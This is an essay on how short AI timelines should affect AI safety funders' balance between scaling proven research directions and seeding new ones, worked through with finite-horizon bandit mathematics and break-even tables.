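# Short AI timelines and how much AI safety funders should explore

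## The choice funders face and the argument from short timelines

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI systems. Philanthropic foundations and individual donors pay for much of it, and they regularly have to choose between expanding established work and trying new ideas. For example, a funder with a fixed budget for the year could help a team of ten researchers, whose methods for monitoring AI systems have already found some use, grow to thirty. Or it could split the same money among five new teams, each with an idea that nobody has tried. The established team will very probably produce more of what it has produced before. Most of the new teams will probably produce little, but the funder will know more about which of the five ideas deserves further money, and one of them may turn out better than anything the established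 team does.

Economists, organisation theorists and computer scientists call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) contrasts "the exploration of new possibilities" with "the exploitation of old certainties", and describes the trade-off through an investor choosing among several opportunities with uncertain returns. The investor can spend money on learning more about them, which improves future returns, or on the one that already seems best, which improves present returns. For a funder, exploration means spending on an option partly to learn how good it is, so that later spending can be better directed. Exploitation means spending on the option that looks best on present evidence. The options are directions, meaning lines of safety work a funder can back, such as a research agenda or a type of policy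 work. A direction is new if the funder knows little about its returns, and proven if the funder thinks it knows them.

Whether the five small grants are worth their cost depends on how often the funder can use what it learns from them. A round is one cycle of funding a direction, seeing a result and choosing again. The horizon is the number of rounds left in which a choice can still make a difference. It depends on how much time is left and how quickly grants produce results. Six years allow six rounds if results take one year, but only two if they take three.

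Transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation drastically, might bring the rounds to an end. Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, gives the examples of AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (if its goals diverged from those its makers intended), AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord chose this threshold because people generally want their plans to produce results before it, and events would probably disrupt any plan that did so afterwards. Treating the threshold as a hard deadline is a simplification, since a disrupted plan could still have some value, but it is a natural one for work meant to make the arrival of transformative AI go well. A person's timelines are a probability distribution over the date of that arrival, and they are short if much of the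 probability falls within the next few years.

### The argument in five premises

From short timelines a simple line of reasoning leads to advice about grants:

1. Exploring costs something now and pays through better choices later.
2. Short timelines leave fewer later choices.
3. So the best amount of exploration falls as timelines shorten.
4. AI safety funding resembles the model behind premises 1 to 3 closely enough for the result to carry over.
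5. There is a proven direction to scale.

Therefore funders with short timelines should shift money from seeding new directions towards scaling proven ones.

Premises 1 to 3 come from the mathematics of the bandit problem, a model of repeated choice among options whose payoffs one learns only by trying them. As Sutton and Barto explain in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a player who explores earns less in the short run but more in the long run, because a better action, once found, can be used many times. Their advice to explore assumes that many steps remain. In *Algorithms to Live By* (2016), Christian and Griffiths give the example of a traveller who discovers an enchanting café on the last night in town and has no chance to go back. The finite-horizon mathematics supports this, and someone who accepts the model and agrees that rounds stay the same length as the years run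 down has little room to dispute the result.

March himself worried that organisations would explore too little. The rewards of exploiting come sooner and are clearer than the rewards of exploring, so an organisation that learns from experience tends to get better at what it already does and to try fewer new things. He thought this was likely to work well in the short run and to be self-destructive in the long run. The argument from short timelines is in effect a reply that the organisation escapes this harm if there is no long run. That is a fair reply as far as it goes, but the tendency March described also gives a funder reason to be a little suspicious of its own agreement with the argument, since it would tend to give more to familiar grantees even without a deadline.

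Premises 4 and 5 are claims about the world that no theorem can settle. Premise 4, the claim of resemblance, combines several claims. In the simplest finite bandit problem, the player knows how many rounds remain, sees each payoff before choosing again, and wants to maximize the total payoff. A safety funder does not know when its deadline will come, and may wait years for a result that is hard to interpret. It may also care less about a running total than about whether humanity gets past one particular danger, in which case ten modest successes could be worth nothing. March mentions three further complications for any investor of this kind: new alternatives may appear, the returns on old ones may change over time, and returns may depend on what others choose. All three are plausible in AI safety. A new kind of AI system can make one research direction obsolete and open another, and a second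 funder's money changes how much the next grant to the same team can add. Such instability has no simple effect on the argument, because it gives a funder more to find out but also makes each finding go out of date sooner.

Premise 5 is a substantive assumption, because the option a funder ranks highest may still be poor. *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term*, an essay on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), considers an extreme case. A researcher believes that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe soon, and that no approach available in the near term can make the catastrophe less likely. The essay concludes that this researcher should work on bigger and slower projects, even though the catastrophe will probably cut them off, because quick work is useless by assumption. Shortening the timelines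 further does not change the conclusion. Few people are so sure that quick work is useless, and if a quick approach has even a modest chance of helping, the choice depends on how large that chance is and how likely the slow projects are to finish. But two people with identical timelines can still reach opposite advice about grants if only one of them thinks that something already works.

### Four reasons for a speculative grant

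In practice, funders combine the two approaches. In September 2026, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* described how Coefficient Giving, a large foundation, was giving its strongest existing grantees room to expand while putting more effort into seeding new organisations. The foundation's fund page, *Navigating Transformative AI*, lists new projects suited to short timelines as a separate category from technical research, governance and the training of new people. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), one of its grantmakers divides the work into answering proposals, renewing past grants while scaling up the best performers, and creating new grantees. The foundation shifted its attention towards the last of these as its timelines shortened.

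That is at least as much exploitation as exploration, although it looks like the reverse of what the five premises recommend. The funder first identifies a gap, such as the lack of a credible scorecard of AI companies, and then looks for a founder who can fill it. The team is new, but the funder already believes it knows what the work is worth. The imaginary funder at the start had to choose between an old team with an old idea and new teams with new ideas, but in practice one kind of novelty often occurs without the other.

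How much short timelines weaken the case for a speculative grant depends on why the funder is making it. The funder may want to learn something, to gain a small chance of a very large result, to build organisations that can use later funding, or to produce material that others can finish. Many grants serve more than one of these purposes, and short timelines can remove one reason for a grant without affecting another.

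Premises 1 to 3 are about grants whose purpose is learning. A lesson that improves every later grant by the same amount is worth nine times that amount with nine rounds left, and nothing in the last round. To find out how far a proposed grant depends on learning, a funder could ask whether it would still make the grant if no one in the field would ever make another. The question covers the whole field because other foundations can learn from one foundation's failed experiment. If the grant looks foolish under that supposition, its appeal depends on the choices that would follow it, and a shorter horizon counts fully against it.

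Some speculative grants would pass the test easily, because their appeal lies in a small chance of an enormous success. Hits-based giving is the policy of accepting many failures for the sake of a few such successes, which can make up for all the rest. In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) set out this policy on behalf of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and said the foundation was open to funding work with a more than 90 per cent chance of failing. In his illustration, a grant that is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths is as good as one of the same size with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000, since each prevents 500 in expectation.

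That calculation doesn't include later grants, so losing later choices doesn't change it. The deadline matters because a grant has to succeed in time. Suppose that both of Karnofsky's grants need three years to take effect, and that there is a one in four chance that transformative AI arrives first and makes the result useless. The expected number of deaths prevented falls from 500 to 375 for each grant, so they remain tied. If the sure grant instead takes effect at once, its figure stays at 500 and it becomes the better choice, but because it is faster, not because it is certain. A funder who gives up long shots because time is short is therefore making a mistake, unless its long shots are also slower than the alternatives.

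They are often slower. Karnofsky argues that one advantage philanthropists have over governments and for-profit investors is that they can support work that may take decades to have an impact. His historical examples include the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution and the early research that led to the contraceptive pill. A short horizon removes the benefit of that patience, but it isn't a reason to be less tolerant of failure.

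Building capacity is different again, because the funder may already be sure what an organisation could do and simply want it to exist by the time it is needed. Coefficient Giving expects new philanthropic money to enter the field and wants grantees to be ready for it: "Organizations need calendar time to expand, hire, and make plans". The essay *We need unhobbled donors* adds that institutions ideally need years to earn the trust of policymakers, the media and AI companies, and that late funding can hardly replace those years. Ord's list of projects with large but slow benefits includes founding a research field, founding an organisation and training students.

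A nearer deadline affects the case for such grants in two opposing ways. It makes delay more harmful, because an organisation that nobody founds this year may not be ready in time. But it also leaves the finished organisation less time to be useful, and if the deadline arrives while the staff are still hiring, the grant will have achieved nothing. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough note, reaches a related conclusion about money in general. If AI systems take over AI research very soon, the field will probably run short of capable people before it runs short of funds, because there will be little time to start projects or train newcomers, and large sums will be hard to spend well. For the funder choosing between ten researchers and five new teams, this somewhat favours the ten researchers. An organisation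 that already has managers and a hiring process can usually put money to use sooner than one that has yet to find an office, though there is a limit to how fast it can grow.

The people who begin a research project may not need to finish it themselves. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues that AI systems able to do research may appear before a programme that would take humans decades is complete, and that people could then direct those systems to continue it. Even a very incomplete agenda would be a useful starting point, since without it people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to investigate. He mainly has in mind agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed agents are and how they reason. Other work, such as AI control (methods for keeping an untrusted AI system from doing damage), is more plausibly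 useful in the short term anyway.

If he is right, such a grant has to produce a usable beginning by the time AI systems can take over the work. With less time, that beginning will be less developed, but not necessarily worthless. Commenters on Vladimir_Nesov's post disagreed about how much of the research's value this preserves. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines still make long-range theory about ten times less useful, mainly because it takes time away from policy and from safety work on existing systems. This comparison with other uses of the time is the right one to make, and the original argument leaves it out. Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that somebody has to decide that the AI researchers will pursue the agenda, and if the people in charge of them have never taken it seriously, the early work will probably have been for nothing.

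## Why exploration loses value as time runs out

The bandit problem behind premises 1 to 3 is named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In *Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári describe it as a game in which a learner picks one option (an "arm") each round and receives a payoff. That payoff is the only new information the learner gets that round, so it learns nothing about the options it didn't pick.

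Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gave an early version with two coins of unknown bias. A player has a fixed number of tosses, chooses a coin for each, and earns a dollar for every head. Robbins stressed that the player never has to say at the end which coin is better. A test toss is therefore worth making only if its result might improve later choices. In a related sampling problem, he described a dilemma that he thought all such designs share: a small preliminary sample gives a poor estimate, while a large one leaves too few observations to make use of a good estimate.

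The problem was notoriously hard. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) repeats the statistician Peter Whittle's story that it exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War until someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. It is hard because the value of trying an option today depends on what the player would do after each possible result, which in turn depends on the results that might follow. In a short game, the player can solve it by working backwards, a method called backward induction. In the last round, the player has no later choices to inform, so the best choice is obvious. That determines the best choice in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the present. For a handful of rounds, the calculation needs only fractions.

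### One proven option and one unknown option

The simplest case is also the closest to the choice between scaling and seeding. The player has two options and wants as many successes as possible. One option has a known success rate, *p*. The other's success rate is unknown, and before trying it the player considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, which Jacko describes as the conventional assumption. Each use of an option counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

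Under this assumption, the player initially expects the unknown option to succeed half the time. One success raises the expected rate to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. In general, after *s* successes and *f* failures, the expected rate is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). The break-even rate is the value of *p* at which the player is indifferent between using the proven option and trying the unknown one. With one round left, the break-even rate is 1/2.

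Now suppose that two rounds are left and that *p* lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Using the proven option twice gives 2*p* expected successes. If the player tries the unknown option first, the first round gives 1/2. Half the time that trial succeeds, and the player stays with the option, whose expected rate is now 2/3. The other half of the time it fails, and the player goes back to the proven option and gets *p*. The total is

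1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × *p*) = 5/6 + *p*/2.

Setting the two totals equal gives

2*p* = 5/6 + *p*/2, so 3*p*/2 = 5/6, and *p* = 5/9, or about 0.556.

With two rounds left, the player should try the unknown option, which is expected to succeed 50 per cent of the time, even if the proven one succeeds 55 per cent of the time. The exploration bonus, the amount added to an option's expected payoff to reflect the value of what the player would learn by trying it, is about 0.056 here.

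With three rounds left, the calculation has one more step. If the unknown option succeeds at first, the player tries it again and can drop it for the last round if it fails. If it fails at first, the player returns to the proven option for both remaining rounds. The expected total from trying the unknown option is 13/12 + 7*p*/6, compared with 3*p* from the proven one, and the two are equal at *p* = 13/22, or about 0.591.

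Trying an unknown option is worth more when more rounds remain, because the player can return to the proven option after a bad result but use the better option in every remaining round after a good one. The expected loss from the first trial is the amount by which the unknown option's expected payoff falls short of the proven one's. An extra round doesn't change that loss, but it gives the player another chance to benefit from a good result.

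The table extends the calculation to five rounds. The last column shows how many more or fewer successes the player can expect over all the remaining rounds by trying the unknown option now instead of using the proven one throughout, assuming the proven option succeeds 60 per cent of the time.

| Rounds left | Break-even rate | Exploration bonus | Gain from trying the unknown option when the proven one succeeds 60% of the time |
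|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.056 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.591 | 0.091 | −0.017 |
| 4 | 0.616 | 0.116 | +0.033 |
| 5 | 0.636 | 0.136 | +0.087 |

When the proven option succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the player should try the unknown option with four rounds left but choose the proven one with three left. The options themselves are the same in both cases. The player knows equally little about the unknown option and would learn just as much from trying it, but with three rounds left has less time to use what they learn.

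A rough upper limit on the value of information helps explain the last column. A player who knew the unknown option's true success rate could choose the better option and expect a success rate of 0.68, which is 0.08 more per round than the proven option gives. Trying the unknown option once lowers the expected number of successes by 0.10. With only one round left after the trial, even knowing the true rate would not make up for that loss, and a single result gives much less information than that.

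The last column also shows that a player loses little by making a mistake near the switching point. A player who explores with three rounds left, having miscounted them as four, loses about a sixtieth of a success. A player who doesn't explore with five rounds left loses more than five times as much. At least in a case like this one, a funder therefore doesn't need to work out whether it has three rounds or four before acting, though the difference between one round and five matters much more.

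### What the break-even rate depends on

Bradt, Johnson and Karlin solved the general case of one known and one unknown option in 1956, as Lattimore (2015) recounts in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*. They showed that the player can assign the unknown option a number, called an index. The best strategy is to use the unknown option as long as its index is higher than the known payoff, and then use the known option until the end. The index depends only on the player's current beliefs about the unknown option and the number of rounds left. In the case above, the index is the break-even rate.

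A player who leaves the unknown option never has a reason to return to it. Using the proven option teaches nothing, so the player's beliefs stay the same while the rounds run down, and the unknown option's index can only fall. For the same reason, a player who is going to explore at all should do it at the start. Exploring later would give up the same expected reward but leave fewer rounds in which to use what the player learned.

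Lattimore defines the index through a stopping problem. Let μ be the option's unknown average payoff, *m* the number of rounds left, and *g* a fee that the player must pay for every round of using the option. The player has to use it at least once and may then stop at any time, on the basis of the results so far. Let τ be the number of rounds for which the player ends up using it. The index is the largest fee *g* for which some stopping rule, with τ between 1 and *m*, satisfies

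E[(μ − *g*) τ] ≥ 0,

where E stands for the expected value. In other words, it is the highest fee per round at which the player would not expect to lose. The two-round example gives a quick check. At a fee of 5/9, the first round loses 1/18 on average, because the expected payoff is only 1/2. If it succeeds, which happens half the time, the second round earns 2/3 − 5/9 = 1/9 on average. Half of 1/9 is 1/18, so the player comes out exactly even.

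Premise 3 for this case also follows from the definition, without any arithmetic. A player with five rounds left can follow any stopping rule available with four, since they can always stop a round early. Removing a round therefore cannot raise the largest affordable fee. This holds whatever the player believed beforehand, which matters because few funders would consider every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely for an untested idea.

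Suppose a funder expects a new direction to succeed one time in ten, and believes this about as firmly as if it had seen one success and nine failures. The break-even rate is 0.100 with one round left, 0.107 with two, 0.114 with three, 0.119 with four and 0.123 with five. These rates are much lower than those in the table, and a proven direction that succeeds 15 per cent of the time would beat the new one at all five horizons. But the rate still rises by 23 per cent from one round to five, close to the 27 per cent in the table. The initial belief strongly affects whether a new direction deserves a trial, but has less effect on how the case for a trial weakens as time passes.

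The exploration bonus also depends on how firmly the player holds the belief. Someone who has used an option eighteen times and seen nine successes expects it to succeed half the time, as does someone who has never used it and considers all rates equally likely. With two rounds left, the experienced player's break-even rate is about 0.508 and the inexperienced player's is 0.556. One more result would barely change the experienced player's estimate, so there is little to gain from seeing it. The bonus rewards only uncertainty that a trial can reduce. A direction that often fails can therefore still deserve almost no bonus if everyone already knows how often it fails.

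### A slow decline, then a steep one

In the table, each lost round lowers the break-even rate by more than the one before it. Going from five rounds to four lowers the rate by 0.020, from four to three by 0.025, from three to two by 0.035, and from two to one by 0.056. Lattimore's main theorem describes the same pattern over much longer horizons, for payoffs that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) instead of being successes or failures.

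In his model each payoff equals the option's true average plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The player's belief about that average is also a bell curve, centred on an expected value ν with variance σ². Its standard deviation σ measures how unsure the player is. Lattimore writes the index as

index = ν + √(2σ² log β),

so that the square root is the exploration bonus, and proves that

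β ≤ *m* / (log *m*)^1.5,

where *m* is again the number of rounds left and log is the natural logarithm, replaced by 1 in the denominator wherever it would be smaller than 1. He also proves a lower bound. It has the same form multiplied by a fixed constant, except that it is smaller if the player is already so sure of the option that the remaining rounds could hardly change the belief. As the horizon grows, the two bounds on β come to differ only by a constant factor.

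With 1,000 rounds left, the upper bound on the bonus is about 2.8 of the player's standard deviations. With 100 rounds left it is about 2.2, with ten about 1.5, and with one it is zero. The bound falls by about 0.7 over the first 900 rounds, by about 0.7 again over the next 90, and by almost 1.5 over the next nine. Per round, it falls about two hundred times as fast over those nine rounds as over the first 900.

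These figures are ceilings, and with few rounds left the true bonus is far below them. For two rounds and σ = 1, the ceiling is about 1.2, while Lattimore's exact value is 0.195. For long horizons, he approximates the bonus by replacing the unknown constant in the lower bound with 1/4, which fitted his computed values well. This approximation gives a bonus of about 2.3 with 1,000 rounds left and 1.4 with 100. At ten rounds it gives zero, which is too low because the bonus cannot be smaller with ten rounds left than with two. The true decline therefore starts from a lower level than the ceilings do, but it has the same general shape. Burnetas and Katehakis (2003), in *Asymptotic Bayes Analysis for the Finite-Horizon One-Armed-Bandit Problem*, also found that the best policies for one known and one unknown option approach simple limits when the horizon is long.

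The same change in timelines can therefore be unimportant or decisive for a funder, depending on how many rounds were left before it. If the horizon shortens from thirty rounds to twenty, the ceiling on the bonus falls from about 1.8 standard deviations to 1.6, which would change few decisions. If it shortens from five rounds to two, the bonus in the simple success-or-failure case falls by more than half. Knowing that timelines have shortened by ten years is not enough to justify moving any money, because the advice depends on how many rounds are left afterwards.

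The standard deviation σ shrinks too, because each trial makes the player more certain of the option's value. In Lattimore's model, a player who starts with no opinion has a σ of 1 after one trial and 1/2 after four. An option's bonus therefore falls during the game both because the deadline is closer and because the player has learned more about the option. A funder that stops trying new directions near the deadline may have done so because little time is left or because it has already learned what it wanted to know.

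### Rules with no end date

Much of the best-known work on bandit problems assumes no fixed end. Jacko distinguishes three schools. The first follows the statistician Donald Berry and studies games with a fixed number of rounds. The second follows John Gittins and studies endless games in which later rewards count for less. The third follows Robbins and studies endless games judged by the average reward per round. In that last setting, any finite amount of exploration leaves the average unchanged, because the average is taken over infinitely many rounds. Jacko says that this school puts finding the better option ahead of how the player finds it. A funder who draws a general lesson such as "keep exploring" from this work should check which kind of game it was proved for.

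The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, is the most famous product of the Robbins school. In each round the player calculates for every option

average payoff so far + √(α log *t* / *T*)

and picks the option with the highest total. Here *t* is the number of the current round, *T* is the number of times the player has tried that option, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the bonus. The rule favours options with few trials behind them, which is sensible. But the bonus contains the number of rounds already played and not the number still to come. If the player leaves an option alone, its bonus keeps growing, even in the last round, when nothing that the player learns can be of use.

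In a game of 1,000 rounds with normally distributed payoffs, an option that the player has tried ten times has a UCB bonus of about 0.96 in round 100, with α = 2. If the player doesn't try the option again, the bonus rises to about 1.18 by round 1,000. By Lattimore's upper bound, the bonus in the finite-horizon index is at most 0.89 in round 100 and zero in the last round. He remarks that a bonus that shrinks towards the end makes a strategy more aggressive than UCB and improves its results in practice.

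UCB was designed to work without knowing when the game will end. Its regret, the expected shortfall compared with always using the best option, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. No strategy that performs reasonably for every set of options can achieve slower growth in the long run. Some other rules based on confidence bounds are designed for games of a given length. Lai's *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* proposes a class of them for a fixed number of observations and shows that they come close to the best possible result as that number becomes large.

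Jacko measured how much the standard rule loses in games of realistic length. He computed the exact performance of several strategies over 120 to 2,400 rounds, using two unknown options with success rates 0.2 apart, such as 0.3 and 0.5. Two common versions of UCB had five to ten times the regret of the optimal strategy, which backward induction finds. Most of the excess came from exploring too much throughout the game, rather than from ignoring the end date. When Jacko reduced the constant α to 0.18, regret fell to around twice the optimal strategy's, even though the adjusted rule still took no account of the rounds remaining.

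The opposite policy, pure exploitation, also did badly. Some of the strategies in Jacko's comparison always pick the option with the best record so far. They often settled on the worse option early and stayed with it, and almost every other strategy beat them. Picking the current favourite is exactly right in the last round, but the case for it weakens quite quickly with more rounds left, and over hundreds of rounds it is close to the worst thing a player can do.

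### Several unknown options

A funder usually chooses among a dozen or so directions whose returns are all uncertain to some degree, rather than between one unknown direction and one whose returns it knows exactly. An obvious way to extend the method is to calculate an index for each direction separately and always pick the direction with the highest index.

Gittins proved in the 1970s that this is exactly optimal, for any number of options, if the game has no end date and the player discounts later payoffs geometrically. Geometric discounting means that each round counts for a fixed fraction, say 90 per cent, of the round before. It can also model a game that might end at any time. The theorem breaks one large problem into many small ones. Lattimore notes that Gittins seems not to have known of a similar index that Bradt, Johnson and Karlin had defined two decades earlier.

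The proof does not apply to a fixed end date. Under geometric discounting, the player discounts the future the same way in every round, so an option that is set aside keeps its index until the player returns to it. With a fixed end date, each round spent on one option leaves fewer rounds for the others, so their indices fall even while the player isn't using them. The options are then no longer independent, and a player who ranks them one at a time can choose the wrong one.

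Lattimore gives an example with two rounds and two unknown options. The first has an expected payoff of zero and a variance of 1. The second has a variance of 1/2, so the player knows more about it. The index adds a bonus of about 0.195 to the first option's expected payoff and 0.113 to the second's, so a player following the index rule chooses the second once its expected payoff is above 0.082. In the exact solution, the player chooses the first, more uncertain option until the second's expected payoff reaches 0.116. Between those two values, the index rule therefore leads to too little exploration. This lowers the expected payoff by at most about 0.035, out of a total of roughly a third.

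The difference seems to matter less over longer games. Lattimore compared the index rule with the optimal strategy for two options over 2,000 rounds, and they behaved similarly. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (Kaufmann, 2016) made the same comparison for two success-or-failure options over horizons of up to 70 rounds, and the results supported using the index as an approximation. Both comparisons involve only two options, so they are weaker evidence about a funder choosing among a dozen.

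Approximations are useful because exact solutions can require too much computation. Jacko's program could solve games with two options exactly for up to 4,440 rounds on a desktop computer, but each further option multiplies the number of situations it must consider. Niño-Mora, in *A Marginal Productivity Index Policy for the Finite-Horizon Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, calls the exact approach impractical for large collections of projects and develops an index that depends on the number of periods remaining. In a randomly generated example with discounting, this index was very close to its value for an endless game even with only a few periods remaining. When later payoffs count for less, rounds beyond the first few add little reason to explore.

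Someone with three or four rounds left and a short list of directions could solve the model exactly, so the starting beliefs are a more serious difficulty than the computation. In ordinary forecasting, a poor initial guess does little lasting harm because the data arrive anyway and correct it. Lattimore points out that a bandit player collects its own data, and that "there is a large price to pay for favouring one arm over another". A player that is too pessimistic about an option rarely tries it, and so sees little that could change its mind. Early in a long game, the bonus may be large enough to make the player try the option anyway. The bonus shrinks as the rounds run out, and with only two or three left it can outweigh very little pessimism. A funder that wrongly dismisses a new direction at that stage will probably never discover the mistake.

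## Less exploration in total can be a larger share of the budget

A funder may well plan its exploration as a share of its budget, for example by reserving a fifth of its grants for new directions, whereas Premise 3 is about the total amount of exploration. It implies that a player with less time left should make fewer exploratory choices, but that player also has fewer choices to make overall. The exploratory share goes up if exploratory choices fall by a smaller percentage than total choices, and down if they fall by a larger one.

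### Two unknown options

Explore-then-commit is a strategy simple enough to show both numbers. The player tries each of two unknown options *m* times, then uses the one with the better average for all the remaining rounds. Let *n* be the horizon and Δ the gap between the two options' true average payoffs, and suppose that single payoffs scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. Lattimore and Szepesvári show in their textbook that the player's regret is then at most

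*m*Δ + *n*Δ exp(−*m*Δ²/4).

The first term is the cost of using the worse option *m* times during the trial. The second is a ceiling on the cost of picking the worse option at the end and keeping it. A longer trial raises the first term and lowers the second, and the sum is smallest at about

*m* = max{1, ⌈(4/Δ²) ln(*n*Δ²/4)⌉},

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The table applies this formula to a gap of 0.5. It also gives the trial length that minimises the regret itself, which is easy to calculate if payoffs follow a normal distribution.

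| Rounds in all | Rounds of exploring, textbook formula | Share | Rounds of exploring, exact minimum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134 | 13% | 76 | 8% |
| 200 | 82 | 41% | 36 | 18% |
| 50 | 38 | 76% | 14 | 28% |
| 20 | 8 | 40% | 6 | 30% |
| 16 | 2 | 13% | 6 | 38% |

Under the textbook formula, total exploration falls with each row of the table, while its share of the budget rises to about three quarters and then collapses at 16 rounds, where the logarithm reaches zero. By then, according to the bound, a trial long enough to tell the options apart would lose more than it could save.

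The collapse comes from the bound rather than the game, since the exact figures don't show it. With 16 rounds the player should still try each option three times (twice is almost as good), and trying each only once is clearly worse. Neither option is proven here and both look equally good beforehand, so the first try sacrifices nothing, because the player has to use one of them anyway. The peak of 76 per cent is also exaggerated. The bound counts the loss from a wrong choice over all *n* rounds, although only *n* − 2*m* are left after the trial, and with 50 rounds the formula leads to a regret of 9.9 where 6.6 is possible. Even with this corrected, the share spent on the trial rises as the horizon shrinks, because the best trial length shrinks more slowly than the horizon.

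The formula also assumes that the player knows the gap Δ, which is odd for someone who doesn't know which option is better. A player who knows only the horizon can guard against the worst possible gap by making *m* proportional to *n* to the power 2/3. If the horizon shrinks to an eighth of its length, the trial shrinks to a quarter, so the trial's share of the horizon doubles.

A strict division into two phases is a simplification. *On Explore-Then-Commit strategies* (Garivier, Lattimore and Kaufmann, 2016) shows that, for two options with normally distributed payoffs, any strategy that explores up to some point and then commits is worse than the best fully sequential one, whether or not the player knows the gap between the options' average payoffs. A player who keeps adjusting has no separate exploration budget, because each round both tests an option and tries to earn from it. The share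 spent on exploration is easiest to define for a funder that decides in advance which grants count as exploration.

### An unlimited supply of new directions

Seeding new directions is more like a game in which the player never runs out of untried options. Berry, Chen and colleagues (1997), in *Bandit Problems With Infinitely Many Arms*, studied a version in which each try of an option succeeds or fails, and the options' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

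A player who tries *K* options and drops each at its first failure has *K* failures. The best of *K* such options fails on average once in every *K* + 1 uses, so using it for the rest of the game adds roughly *n*/*K* more failures. The sum *K* + *n*/*K* is smallest when *K* is the square root of *n*. Berry and colleagues turned this into a full strategy, in which the player drops each option at its first failure until one succeeds √*n* times in a row or the player reaches option number √*n*, and then stays with the best so far. They proved that this leads to at most about 2√*n* failures, and that no strategy can get below about √(2*n*) in a long game.

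With 10,000 rounds the player tries at most 100 options, and with 2,500 rounds at most 50. Cutting the horizon to a quarter halves this maximum but doubles it as a share of the rounds, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. The share of time spent learning rises by a little less, because an option lasts about ln *n* rounds on average before its first failure. In a related strategy with a fixed learning period, learning takes up 921 of the 10,000 rounds (9 per cent) and 391 of the 2,500 (16 per cent).

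The same authors compare their strategies with one that gives up on the first option after one failure, on the second after two failures in a row, and so on. This strategy's success rate approaches 100 per cent in an endless game. Over 500 rounds it reaches only 79 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for the better strategies, because the player waits too long before abandoning mediocre options.

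The square root depends on how common excellent options are. Wang, Audibert and Munos, in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits*, describe this with a number β: the chance that a new option comes within a small distance ε of the best possible payoff is proportional to ε to the power β. With evenly spread success rates β is 1, so demanding an option twice as close to the best makes it half as likely to turn up. If β is 2, it becomes a quarter as likely. *K* tries then get the player to within roughly *K* to the power −1/β of the best, and the same balancing of costs gives

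*K* proportional to *n* to the power β/(1 + β).

Wang and colleagues proved that no choice beats this one by more than logarithmic factors if β is at least 1 or the best possible options give the maximum reward every time. If neither holds, their method uses *n* to the power β/2, and they left open whether one can do better.

If the horizon is cut to a quarter of its length and β = 1/2 (with perfect options possible), the number of new options falls to 63 per cent of its former level, while the number per round rises to 2.5 times its former level. With β = 2, the total falls to 40 per cent and the number per round rises to 1.6 times its former level. With β = 9, the total falls to 29 per cent and the number per round rises by only 15 per cent. So a funder who thinks that outstanding directions are extremely rare should cut the number of new ones almost in proportion to the horizon. These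 are growth rates for long games, with unspecified constant factors, so they are of little use for a horizon of four or five rounds.

A real list of candidate directions is finite. Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues (2020), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms*, found that for β = 1, a player with fewer than √*n* options, where *n* is the number of rounds, has enough rounds to try them all. A player with more options should pick about √*n* at random and ignore the rest, since trying each one even once would take too many rounds. Taken at face value, this means that a player with a dozen directions should try them all if there are at least 144 rounds, so a cut from 1,000 rounds to 200 would not change how many the player tries.

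Bayati and colleagues also found in simulations that a greedy player, who tries every option once and then always uses the one with the best average, did better than a player using the UCB rule, even when the UCB player was restricted to a well-chosen number of options. Greedy play on a random subset did best. Picking the current favourite was close to the worst policy in Jacko's results, but Jacko's players had only two options and could get stuck on the wrong one. Among many options, several are nearly as good as the best, and a greedy player whose favourite disappoints soon moves on to one of them. *Information maximization for a broad variety of multi-armed bandit games* (Barbier–Chebbah, Vestergaard and Masson, 2025) presents a method with a similar simplification for games with a known end and too many options to test, in which the player chooses each round only between something new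 and the current favourite. A funder following this approach would make one broad set of small first grants, then fund whatever has the best record, and spend little on second chances for projects with middling results.

Berry and colleagues list cases where their model's assumptions fail, all of which have counterparts in research funding. Candidate drugs may resemble one another, so testing one provides information about the next; workers get better at a job by doing it; and successful oil wells differ in value. A funder also starts with the directions that look most promising rather than drawing them at random, so the tenth new direction is worth less than the first. Later work has relaxed some of the assumptions. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025), for instance, lets an option's payoff change from round to round but keeps the assumption about β.

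### Patients inside and outside a trial

Unlike these games, the patient-horizon problem, which medical statisticians have studied, includes a proven option. In this problem, *N* patients will need treatment. Some enter a trial, and the rest then receive whichever treatment looks better. Choosing the size of the trial is the dilemma that Robbins described for preliminary samples.

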